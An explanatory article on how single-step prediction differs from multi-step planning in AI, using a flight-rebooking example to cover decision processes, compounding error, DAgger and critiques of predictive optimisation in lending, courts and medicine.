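# Single-step prediction and multi-step planning in AI systems

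## What separates a single-step task from a multi-step one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much of a job they carry out. Many everyday systems make one prediction from one input. For example, a filter labels an email as spam, a bank's model scores a card payment for fraud, and a phone turns a spoken sentence into text. People or ordinary software then do the rest. Other jobs, such as repairing a program, driving across a city or reorganising a trip, need a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers in automated planning and in reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from the results of their own actions) have worked on such jobs for decades, and AI developers now build language models into systems meant to do them.

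A *single-step task* takes one input and produces one output, which does not change the next input. A *multi-step task* needs a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the system takes the next. *When AI Plans Ahead*, a 2019 article in The Gradient by four IBM researchers, makes roughly the same distinction. It contrasts image classification, which assigns a label such as "bird" to a picture, with planning a holiday, which takes several bookings and decisions.

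Suppose a passenger is flying from Lisbon to Oslo with a change of planes in Frankfurt, and her first flight is late. A system called the connection predictor estimates the probability that she will miss the second flight. Another system, the rebooking agent, has to get her to Oslo. It must look for seats, cancel the old ticket, buy a new one, perhaps find a hotel, and deal with whatever goes wrong on the way.

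### Predicting the missed connection

The connection predictor uses supervised learning, which Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook describes in *Supervised Learning Foundations*. Developers collect training examples that pair input features with the value to predict. Here the input x might hold the minutes between landing and departure, the distance between the gates, and whether the passenger must clear passport control. The label y is 1 if she missed the flight and 0 if she caught it. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that turns x into a probability p.

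To compare candidate functions the algorithm needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice for a yes-or-no label is the log loss:

loss(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Suppose the predictor gives p = 0.8. If the passenger misses her flight, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If she catches it, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the predictor had given 0.99 and she caught the flight, the loss would have been about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Training adjusts the function until the mean loss over the examples is small.

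All of those examples are from the past, but the airline wants predictions about next week. Using them to predict future cases assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, meaning the same mix of passengers, airports and delays, with the same relation between these and the outcome. If Frankfurt opens a new terminal, that assumption fails, and a low loss on old records is no longer strong evidence that the model will predict well.

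A less obvious assumption is that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. If gate staff hold the plane for everyone with p above 0.7, many of those passengers will catch their flights, and next year's training records will show long delays followed by successful connections. As long as nobody acts on the predictions in a way that creates this kind of feedback, each prediction is a separate single-step task, and a predictor that scores ten thousand passengers a day does ten thousand of them.

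### Rebooking the journey

Labels are much harder to get for the rebooking agent. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto point out that examples of good behaviour that are both correct and representative of every situation the agent will meet are rarely available in interactive problems. Whether the agent was right to cancel the old ticket at 18:05 may depend on which seats were still for sale at 18:20.

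The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which the same textbook defines in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Its terms apply to the rebooking agent as follows.

- The *state* is the situation at a given step: where the passenger is, what time it is, which tickets she holds, which flights have seats, how much money is left.
- An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as searching for flights, holding a seat, cancelling a ticket or paying.
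- The *transition* function gives the probability of each possible next state s′ and reward r once the agent takes action a in state s. Sutton and Barto write it p(s′, r | s, a).
- The *reward* is a single number that arrives after each action. The designers might subtract the money spent and add a bonus if the passenger reaches Oslo before a nine o'clock meeting.
- A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.
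- The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which actions and consequences must be linked.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future. If the airline allows one free change per ticket, the state must record whether the agent has already used it.

The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible on average. The return from step t onward is a discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

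Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts now. Suppose the agent can cancel the old ticket for an immediate refund worth +2, but the cheapest remaining seat then costs it −6 at the next step. It can instead ask the airline to move the old ticket to another flight, which brings 0 now and a fee of −1 at the next step. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so cancelling returns 2 and the transfer returns 0. With γ = 0.9, cancelling returns 2 − 5.4 = −3.4 and the transfer returns −0.9. The transfer is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.4.

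Sutton and Barto come close to a formal boundary between the two kinds of task when they discuss a myopic agent, which has γ = 0. If every action influenced only the immediate reward, this agent could maximise the whole return by taking the best immediate reward each time, and looking ahead would gain it nothing. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for large language models (LLMs) in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They describe training on single responses as a "degenerate" decision process that ends after one output, with horizon T = 1, and training agents as a process with T greater than 1.

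An agent can complete a multi-step task without planning. *Planning* means choosing which actions to take, and in what order, by their expected later consequences. An agent can instead follow a policy as simple as a lookup table. For example, "If the passenger misses a flight, book the next one by the same airline" is a policy, and it would probably get many passengers home. Completing a multi-step task therefore doesn't show that a system plans, since planning is only one way to do it.

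### Hidden information and changing plans

The agent never sees the full state. It receives an airline's web page, which may be ten minutes old, and it cannot look up whether the crew of the evening flight is about to run out of legal working hours. Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a travel agent that does not know whether a flight will be cancelled or the luggage lost, and that can lose a room to another customer while booking it. A task is *partially observable* when the system's observations do not determine what state it is in. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) treats this as the normal condition of agents in real environments, physical or virtual.

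The formal version, the partially observable Markov decision process, adds observations to the list above. The agent must choose each action based on the history of what it has observed and done, because no single observation is enough. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes WebShop, a simulated online shop, in these terms. The observation is the current page and the instruction, the action is a search or a click, and the shop returns the next page. Rebooking a flight through airline websites has the same structure. Partial observability makes an agent much harder to build. *Dimensions of Complexity Revisited*, from the first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, rates uncertain sensing as the feature that adds the most difficulty.

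Hidden information also affects how long a plan stays useful. A *fixed plan* is a list of actions chosen before the first one is taken, such as catching the 19:10 to Copenhagen and then the 21:40 to Oslo. The simplest form of classical planning produces plans of this kind. *An Introduction to Planning in Artificial Intelligence* (Oikonomou, 2023) describes a planner that finds the whole sequence offline and plays no part in carrying it out. Fixing the plan in advance loses nothing in a world that is fully observable, deterministic and known, because observations made along the way would add no information.

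The Gradient article models boarding a connecting bus at an airport as an action with two possible outcomes, caught and missed, and a fixed list of actions has no step for a missed bus. One solution is to prepare branches in advance (if the 19:10 has gone, try the 20:30 through Stockholm). Another is to observe the result of every action before choosing the next. This takes computing time at the moment of acting, but preparing branches requires someone to foresee them all. Most real agents presumably need both methods, like the delivery robot in *Agent Design Space*, which can plan its day in advance but can't predict whom it will meet in the corridors.

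### Planning, execution and knowledge

When a flight-booking agent fails, it helps to know which part of its work went wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses such an agent to illustrate the difference between planning, execution and knowledge. It defines *planning* as deciding which steps to take and in what order. The agent's plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. *Execution* is carrying out those steps, which includes keeping track of the current state. *Knowledge* is information about the steps and how to combine them.

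The rebooking agent's planning, execution and knowledge can each fail separately. If it cancels the old ticket before securing a new one, the plan was bad. If the plan was sound but the agent entered 12 May instead of 21 May, or lost track of which seat it was holding, execution failed. The agent may also lack knowledge, such as the fact that some airlines cancel the return flight when a passenger skips an outbound leg, and careful planning and execution will not make up for that.

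A test that records only success or failure cannot show whether a system lacked knowledge, made a bad plan, or executed a good plan badly. To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues gave language models both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, and the plan was a list of the words to look up at each turn. The models had to keep a running total, so their errors were mostly errors of execution. These causes are harder to separate in an agent that revises its plan after every observation, because a mistake in tracking the state can lead to a bad plan one step later.

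### How long is a task?

There are at least three ways to count. The figures below are invented, but they are not far-fetched for parts of the rebooking job.

| Part of the job | Agent's steps | Clock time | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a refund claim and wait for the reply | 2 | 9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Compare 400 fares, one request each | 400 | 2 minutes | 7 hours |
| Change one flight with a single booking command | 1 | 3 seconds | 10 minutes |

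The refund claim takes the most elapsed time but the least human effort. The fare comparison involves the most steps and the most human effort, but it takes two minutes.

The number of steps in a task also depends on what we count as one action. Sutton and Barto note that the steps of a decision process need not match fixed intervals of real time. In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, or choices of where to go. Similarly, rebooking can take thirty clicks on a website or one command to a booking system, even though the passenger's problem is the same.

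Human working time avoids that problem, but it depends on the human. An experienced travel agent might need ten minutes for a task that would take the passenger an hour. The *time horizon* of an AI system is therefore measured in skilled-human working time. It is the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the system runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. Sinha and colleagues use the same 50% threshold for what they call horizon length, but they count steps, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

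### Borderline cases

Whether a task is single-step or multi-step depends on what counts as one output (a word, a reply, a booking), so that has to be decided first. In most cases, the task is then multi-step if an output changes something outside the system that its next input will reflect. Otherwise it is single-step, however much computation goes on inside the system. Engineers can still treat a multi-step task as a series of single predictions if always choosing the output that looks best right now doesn't make the total result worse.

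*Supervised Learning Foundations* gives a small example of a model that predicts whether a user will read or skip an article, based partly on whether the user already knows the author. The prediction alone is a single-step task. It becomes part of a multi-step task if a recommender, the software that picks which articles a website shows, uses it to choose articles, because showing an unknown author today can make that author known tomorrow and so change the model's input. A recommender that maximises the next click is then following a myopic policy in a multi-step task. This matters very little if the operator only wants a click now, but it may matter a great deal if the operator wants the user to still be visiting in a year.

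Text generators are harder to classify because two descriptions of them are correct. A language model emits one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds it to the input for the next, so by one description it takes hundreds of steps per answer. Yet until the answer is complete, the model has changed nothing outside the text and received no new information. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a whole response as one action, and they distinguish text that only communicates from structured actions that call a tool or alter an environment. On that reading, a model does a single-step task when it writes a new itinerary for the passenger to book herself. The task becomes multi-step if the model's text triggers purchases and the airline's replies come back as input. Because the label describes how the system interacts with the world, it is a poor guide to how hard the thinking is. A good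 itinerary may take a lot of planning to write, even though the model produces it as one output.

A weather model also feeds its output back into itself. It might predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, then use that prediction to forecast the next six hours, repeating this until it reaches ten days. Errors can grow along the chain, as they can for agents. But the model has no actions to choose among, and its forecast doesn't affect the atmosphere. In the vocabulary above, it supplies transitions without actions or rewards. The model could forecast fog over Copenhagen, and the rebooking agent could then use that forecast to choose a route.

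The last case is a fixed pipeline. An airline might chain four predictors: one reads the scanned ticket, one estimates the delay, one gives the probability of a missed connection, and one picks the message to send. A mistake in the first spoils the rest, but the pipeline is still a single-step system with several stages, because engineers chose the order in advance and nothing outside changes until the message goes out. If the third stage also cancelled the passenger's seat whenever the probability was high, and the fourth searched for the remaining flights, the task would become multi-step, even though the software would hardly change. The only planning would still be the engineers' choice of order.

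## Why have so many successful AI applications been single predictions?

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told business executives that almost all of AI's recent progress was of one type: software that takes some input, A, and quickly produces a simple response, B. A photo tagger, for example, takes a picture and outputs whether it contains people. Ng was describing supervised learning. He added a rule of thumb that developers could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person under a second, such as spotting suspicious behaviour on security video or deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He repeated the rule on stage at a trade show a few weeks later. Lashinsky, in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (2017), reports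 that Ng also expected it to be a very long time before a computer could hold an entertaining interview in front of an audience.

The rule is out of date as a rough guide to the limits of AI, which is how many people would have taken it, although strictly it only covers quick tasks and doesn't rule out automating slower ones. Tanmay Gupta, in *From Prediction to Action*, describes coding agents that start from a general description of what a program should do, look through the existing code, test their changes and return working software, which would take a programmer much longer than a second. Ng also wrote that supervised learning needed a huge amount of labelled data, whereas a manager can now ask a language model in one sentence to sort complaints by topic. The rule still describes well what companies were deploying in 2016, and there are several reasons why such tasks were easier to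 automate than a job like rebooking a passenger.

### Why prediction was easier to automate

Labels were plentiful. Ng estimated that a photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. Those are expensive to produce, but many businesses collect labels without trying, whenever a user clicks on an advertisement or scrolls past it, moves a message to the spam folder, or disputes a card payment. Langley noted in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (1997) that software that gives advice also gets a training example each time a user accepts or overrides a recommendation.

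Records of multi-step work contain much less of what a learner needs than records of single predictions. If a job has ten steps with three options at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to do it, and a record of one employee doing it covers only one. It doesn't show what would have happened if she had chosen differently at step four.

Feedback also came quickly. A click arrives within seconds and belongs to one advertisement, so an advertising team can run two models side by side and soon see which one gets more clicks. A system that gets its result only after many actions has to solve *credit assignment*, which means working out which actions caused the result. Fast feedback isn't essential, however. Lenders use models that predict default, even though it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays, as *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out.

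Another advantage is that an error usually affects only the case where it occurred. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 receipts a day, and a classifier files each one under travel, medical or household costs with 95% accuracy. About 500 receipts a day will be misfiled. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another no more likely, the daily total has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. On roughly nineteen days out of twenty, the classifier will make between 456 and 544 errors, so the insurer can plan its staffing around that range.

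The classifier also gives a confidence score for each receipt, and clerks check the 2,000 with the lowest scores. Suppose 400 of the 500 errors are among those, and the clerks correct 380 of them. That leaves 120 errors, for an overall accuracy of 98.8%. At a minute per receipt, checking takes 33 hours of work a day, compared with 167 hours for filing everything by hand.

The error count is higher if errors cluster. Suppose a supermarket chain changes its receipt layout, and the classifier misfiles all 800 of the chain's receipts with high confidence. The total rises to about 1,260 errors, and the clerks don't see the new ones because the confidence scores are high. Even then, Monday's misfiled receipts don't change which receipts arrive on Tuesday. But if the rebooking agent wrongly cancels a ticket, that changes everything it does next.

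The success rate of single predictions is also easy to measure. The developer sets aside some labelled examples, runs the model on them and counts the errors, and a buyer can compare the result with what its own staff achieve. But they have to choose the right measure. If 1,000 out of a million card payments are fraudulent, a filter that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. A filter that catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest payments raises 950 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. But the bank can work this out before it blocks anyone's card.

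Single-prediction systems are also easier to regulate, for the same reason. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency thinks exhaustive testing of bounded inputs and outputs may not be practical for such devices. It is considering an approach closer to how hospitals assess human clinicians, with additional tests for systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

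The last cause is that people or ordinary software were already doing the rest of the job. Ng warned executives that the quick tasks he had in mind are often part of a larger business process, and that executives would have to work out how to connect them to it. In radiology, many of those connections already existed. Pouyan Golshani, an interventional radiologist, points out in a 2026 press release from his company GigHz, *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*, that the field already had digital images, common file standards and systems that deliver each scan to the person who reads it. A developer only had to add a prediction at one point in that process. In internal medicine, the relevant facts may be spread across notes, lab results, medication lists and earlier visits.

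These explanations are plausible, but it is hard to say how much each one matters. Golshani's study describes where authorisations are concentrated but does not test why. Some tasks may also have become single predictions because researchers found it convenient to define them that way. Langley complained in 1997 that machine learning had narrowed to simple classification and simple reactive behaviour, partly because a public collection of datasets made classification experiments easy to run and companies interested in data mining rewarded them. Computer vision researchers had traditionally treated understanding an image as a multi-step process, but by then most of those who applied learning to it treated it as one-step classification.

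### Predictors in use

Medical imaging has an unusually good public record because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. The update of 4 September 2026 contains 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Golshani and Mary Joseph found nearly the same share in the records up to December 2025, where 1,094 of 1,430 devices were in radiology. They also found that the FDA authorised an average of 1.8 AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014, and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025.

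Devices on the list don't necessarily make diagnoses. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 devices in July 2025, the most common product code, with 58 clearances, was for automated image processing. The list also shows only that companies are allowed to sell these devices, and hospitals may hardly use some of them.

In lending and insurance, the figures come from companies' own claims, which Wang and colleagues collected on the website for their paper. Upstart, a lending company, claimed that software alone made over 75% of its loan decisions. The reinsurer SCOR claimed that human underwriters looked at fewer than 5% of the life insurance applications that went through its Velogica system. These are marketing claims from 2023 or earlier, and they measure how much of the work is automated, not the quality of the decisions.

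A predictive tool can be much less accurate in use than its developer claims. In 2017 Epic, a large American healthcare software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the single version meant for all hospitals.

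Advertising systems and spam filters almost certainly make far more predictions than any of these, since they produce one for every advertisement or message they consider. No list like the FDA's covers these systems, so an outsider can't easily count them or check their error rates.

### Were most successful applications predictions?

Ng's "almost all" was an expert's judgement about recent progress, not a count. The FDA's list comes close to a census of one field, although the agency says it isn't comprehensive. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 potential examples of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. But they were looking for such systems, partly by reading the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", so their collection can't show what share of all AI applications work this way.

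Whether single predictions are more common than plans also depends on what we count. One busy spam filter produces more outputs than thousands of factory schedules do. Nobody knows which is ahead if we count products or money saved.

Route planning is the most familiar counterexample. A navigation app returns a sequence of roads, and whether the first turn is good depends on the roads it leads to. The app predicts how long each stretch will take in current traffic, but it then searches for the route with the shortest total time. Langley's 1997 survey mentions learning systems for large logistics problems and for scheduling at NASA, both of which involve many choices that depend on one another.

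Such problems were tractable because someone could write down the rules. A truck that leaves Hamburg is no longer in Hamburg, and one crew can't work on two flights at once. Software that has these rules can compute the consequences of a schedule without labelled examples of good ones, and planning algorithms search through the possibilities. Many people call this software operations research rather than AI, which makes "most AI is prediction" partly true by definition. Until a few years ago, most systems that learn from examples probably did make single predictions. If AI includes planning and scheduling software, there are no data to show that most of it is prediction.

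General-purpose language models have weakened the claim since 2023, even for learned systems, though by less than their popularity suggests. Writing a summary for someone to read is still a single-step task. Conversations are less clear-cut, because each reply affects what the user types next. The coding agents that Gupta describes are multi-step, since they change files, run tests and choose their next change based on which ones fail.

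Medicine seems to be moving the same way more slowly. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes a progression from detecting a condition to triage, then diagnosis, and eventually guidance on treatment. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August that covers agentic systems, but the agency is still asking the public how to regulate them.

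### A good prediction is not yet a good decision

Wang and colleagues object to a narrower group of systems than Ng's A-to-B software. They use the term *predictive optimization* for using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A spam filter doesn't fit this definition. The table gives four of their eight case studies.

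| System | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Foster care or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
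| ImpactPro | A patient's need for care | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

Each model predicts something measurable as a proxy for what the institution cares about. ImpactPro can predict costs accurately and still be a poor measure of need, because patients with less access to care cost less.

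Even a model that predicts exactly the right outcome can be a poor guide to whom to help. Suppose a college can offer tutoring to one student. Ana has an 80% chance of dropping out because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring would reduce that to 78%. Ben has a 40% chance because he is failing mathematics, and tutoring would reduce it to 20%. A perfect model of dropout risk ranks Ana first, although tutoring would reduce her risk by 2 percentage points and Ben's by 20. The model estimates p₀, the probability of dropping out without tutoring, but the college needs to know p₀ − p₁, where p₁ is the probability with tutoring.

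Past records often can't supply p₁, and past decisions may also distort the estimate of p₀. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. The decision can also change the outcome directly, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

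Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems don't require estimating cause and effect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues respond that few real problems are like this, and that finding the best intervention required a causal model in every problem they encountered.

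That answer may be too strong, because ranking by risk can work without a full causal model if the people at highest risk also benefit most. If tutoring cut every student's risk by a quarter, Ana's risk would fall by 20 percentage points and Ben's by 10, so choosing Ana by risk would be correct. To find out whether benefit does rise with risk, the college would have to offer tutoring to some students and not to others. That experiment would take time and money, reducing the savings in both that are a large part of prediction's appeal.

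Wang and colleagues raise several further objections, starting with how hard social outcomes are to predict. They cite a finding that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A tool built in one place may also fail in another. One risk score used in American courts was developed from 1.5 million cases, but in some of the courts that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so these courts detain too many people. When two groups have different rates of the outcome, a score that is equally well calibrated for both can't also give them equal false positive rates, except in special cases. People learn to game the inputs, and a proper appeals system uses up much of the labour that automation saved.

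In the 2023 draft of the paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify each use. In the version published in 2024, they argue instead that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms". As evidence, they check eight systems against seven objections, having chosen systems that were widespread and had serious effects on people's lives. Many of the 56 ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica. They attribute this largely to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is fair, but it makes the general conclusion less secure than the individual cases against COMPAS or ImpactPro.

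Johnson and Zhang, whom the paper also discusses, reasonably reply that existing bureaucratic rules are crude and that officials rarely test whether they work. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and a court that stops using a risk score still has to decide whom to release. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but respond that simple formulas a clerk can apply by hand often do about as well as machine learning, and that an institution with too few places could hold a lottery among everyone who qualifies. They also accept that the justification needed depends on the stakes, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and advertises to them needs much less than a court.

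In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston and Kawakami propose judging tools case by case, using questions for developers about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Wang and colleagues do something similar in practice, since their paper includes a rubric of 27 questions. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues would not let a developer go ahead without good answers.

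The gap between prediction and benefit also appears in AI medical devices, many of which fall outside the definition of predictive optimisation because they describe a patient's present condition. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on the 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and three were evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The other devices may well help patients. But most existing trials concentrate on accuracy, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, and an accurate reading helps a patient only if it improves the treatment.

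### Are prediction tasks only proxies?

Gupta, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, similarly complains that AI researchers work on "proxy tasks", such as drawing boxes around objects, transcribing speech and generating fluent text, and wrongly assume that these represent economic value. He argues that the tasks people pay for need a sequence of actions in a changing environment, and that researchers should work on those tasks directly in 2026. Computer vision researchers, for example, would study a model as one part of a system that operates a computer or a robot.

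Companies pay for single predictions that are part of a valuable process. A bank saves money when a model flags a stolen card, even though other software blocks the payment and a person phones the customer.

Gupta's historical example is *semantic parsing*, the conversion of sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. Language researchers spent years on it because they assumed that any system that understood language would need it, but today's language models manage without doing it explicitly. The example also partly weakens Gupta's argument, because those models learned largely by predicting the next word of a text, which is a very pure proxy task. Langley's 1997 complaint has a similarly mixed record, since researchers went on treating vision as one-step classification and some of Ng's best examples came from that work.

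Gupta is more convincing when he writes that single predictions hide many of the weaknesses of current models. The weaknesses he lists are in persistent memory, keeping to a goal over a long time, responding to human feedback, and coping with uncertainty as the situation changes. A speech recogniser can score perfectly on a transcription test without any of these abilities, but an assistant that books a journey by phone has to remember, twenty minutes into the call, that the passenger can't leave before noon.

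## What happens when a one-step predictor is used over and over?

Suppose the rebooking agent needs thirty clicks to change a ticket and gets each one right 99% of the time. If one wrong click ruins the booking, its chance of success is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. By contrast, each mistake by the insurer's receipt classifier affects only one receipt.

### Success over many steps

*Step accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a system performs a single step correctly. If p stays constant, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the system completes t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the longest task that it completes with probability s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms:

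t = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula as an illustration and stress that real models break its assumptions. The table shows the results rounded down to whole steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 223 |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but the tasks a model can complete with 50% success become about ten times longer. For a small error rate e = 1 − p, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the task length at 50% success is about 0.69/e, and halving the error rate doubles that length. If a developer's models improve from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the task length doubles each time, although the developer might think progress is levelling off because the accuracy gains are shrinking.

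Requiring higher reliability greatly reduces the number of steps a system can complete. In this model, the length at 80% success is always about 32% of the length at 50%. A system that completes 1,000 steps half the time could complete only 14 steps with 99% reliability.

Errors may also make later errors more likely, because a language model's mistakes stay in its input and can mislead it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a failure probability that grows as q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate without earlier mistakes and c measures their influence. If q is 1% and c is 5%, the failure probability at step 50 is about 11%, and the expected number of mistakes in fifty steps is 2.1 instead of 0.5. These values are invented, since the paper does not fit c to data. The probability of a flawless run is still 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, because c has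 no effect until the first mistake. The influence of earlier errors therefore matters for tasks that can succeed despite a few mistakes.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Independence fails more damagingly when a system learns by copying someone. In *behaviour cloning*, developers record what an expert does in each situation and train a policy on the recordings by ordinary supervised learning. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. If the trained policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves towards the verge, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to steer wrong again. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

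Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short derivation of the worst case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy performs a task of length T, errs with probability ε per step in situations that the expert visits, and fails at every step after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the policy then loses that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most εT(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 steps out of 100, but about 18.8 out of 200. If each error affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

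The general bound is due to Ross and Bagnell, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it like this:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy, J(π*) is that of the expert's policy, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Many policies will do far better than this, for example because the car drifts back to the middle of the road by itself. But in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

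### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples from the situations the learner gets into.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner's policy performs the task, mistakes included. In some versions the expert still chooses a random fraction of the actions, and this fraction shrinks from round to round.
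3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action she would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the resulting policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the rebooking agent searches for the wrong date, it needs only a few more clicks to recover, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If it cancels the last seat to Oslo, the journey may be ruined even if an expert takes over. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is again proportional to T².

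Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. With behaviour cloning, training on more of the human's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

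In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the effect of every button press. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing right against one, and the cloned policy often left him stuck there. DAgger's later training sets included those positions. With the best version of DAgger, Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300.

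The improvement was much smaller on handwritten words, where the only feedback from one prediction to the next was the previous letter. Letter accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger depends on an expert that can label situations on demand. A program can do this easily, but a human finds it harder to say how she would steer a kart that somebody else is steering.

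### When does the horizon penalty disappear?

Letting a learner query the expert without limit doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can get its shortfall below roughly |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible states and N is the number of demonstrations. The same limit holds for a learner that queries the expert during N practice runs. It will still miss some states, and it won't know what the expert would do there or where its own actions would lead. The proof constructs a task in which this ignorance greatly increases the shortfall.

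Behaviour cloning already reaches that limit when the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, so on some tasks DAgger can't beat it. DAgger's guarantee is linear in T only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, so the two results are consistent. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that an exact model of the environment's transitions reduces the worst-case shortfall by a factor of at least √T, or about ten for a task of 100 steps.

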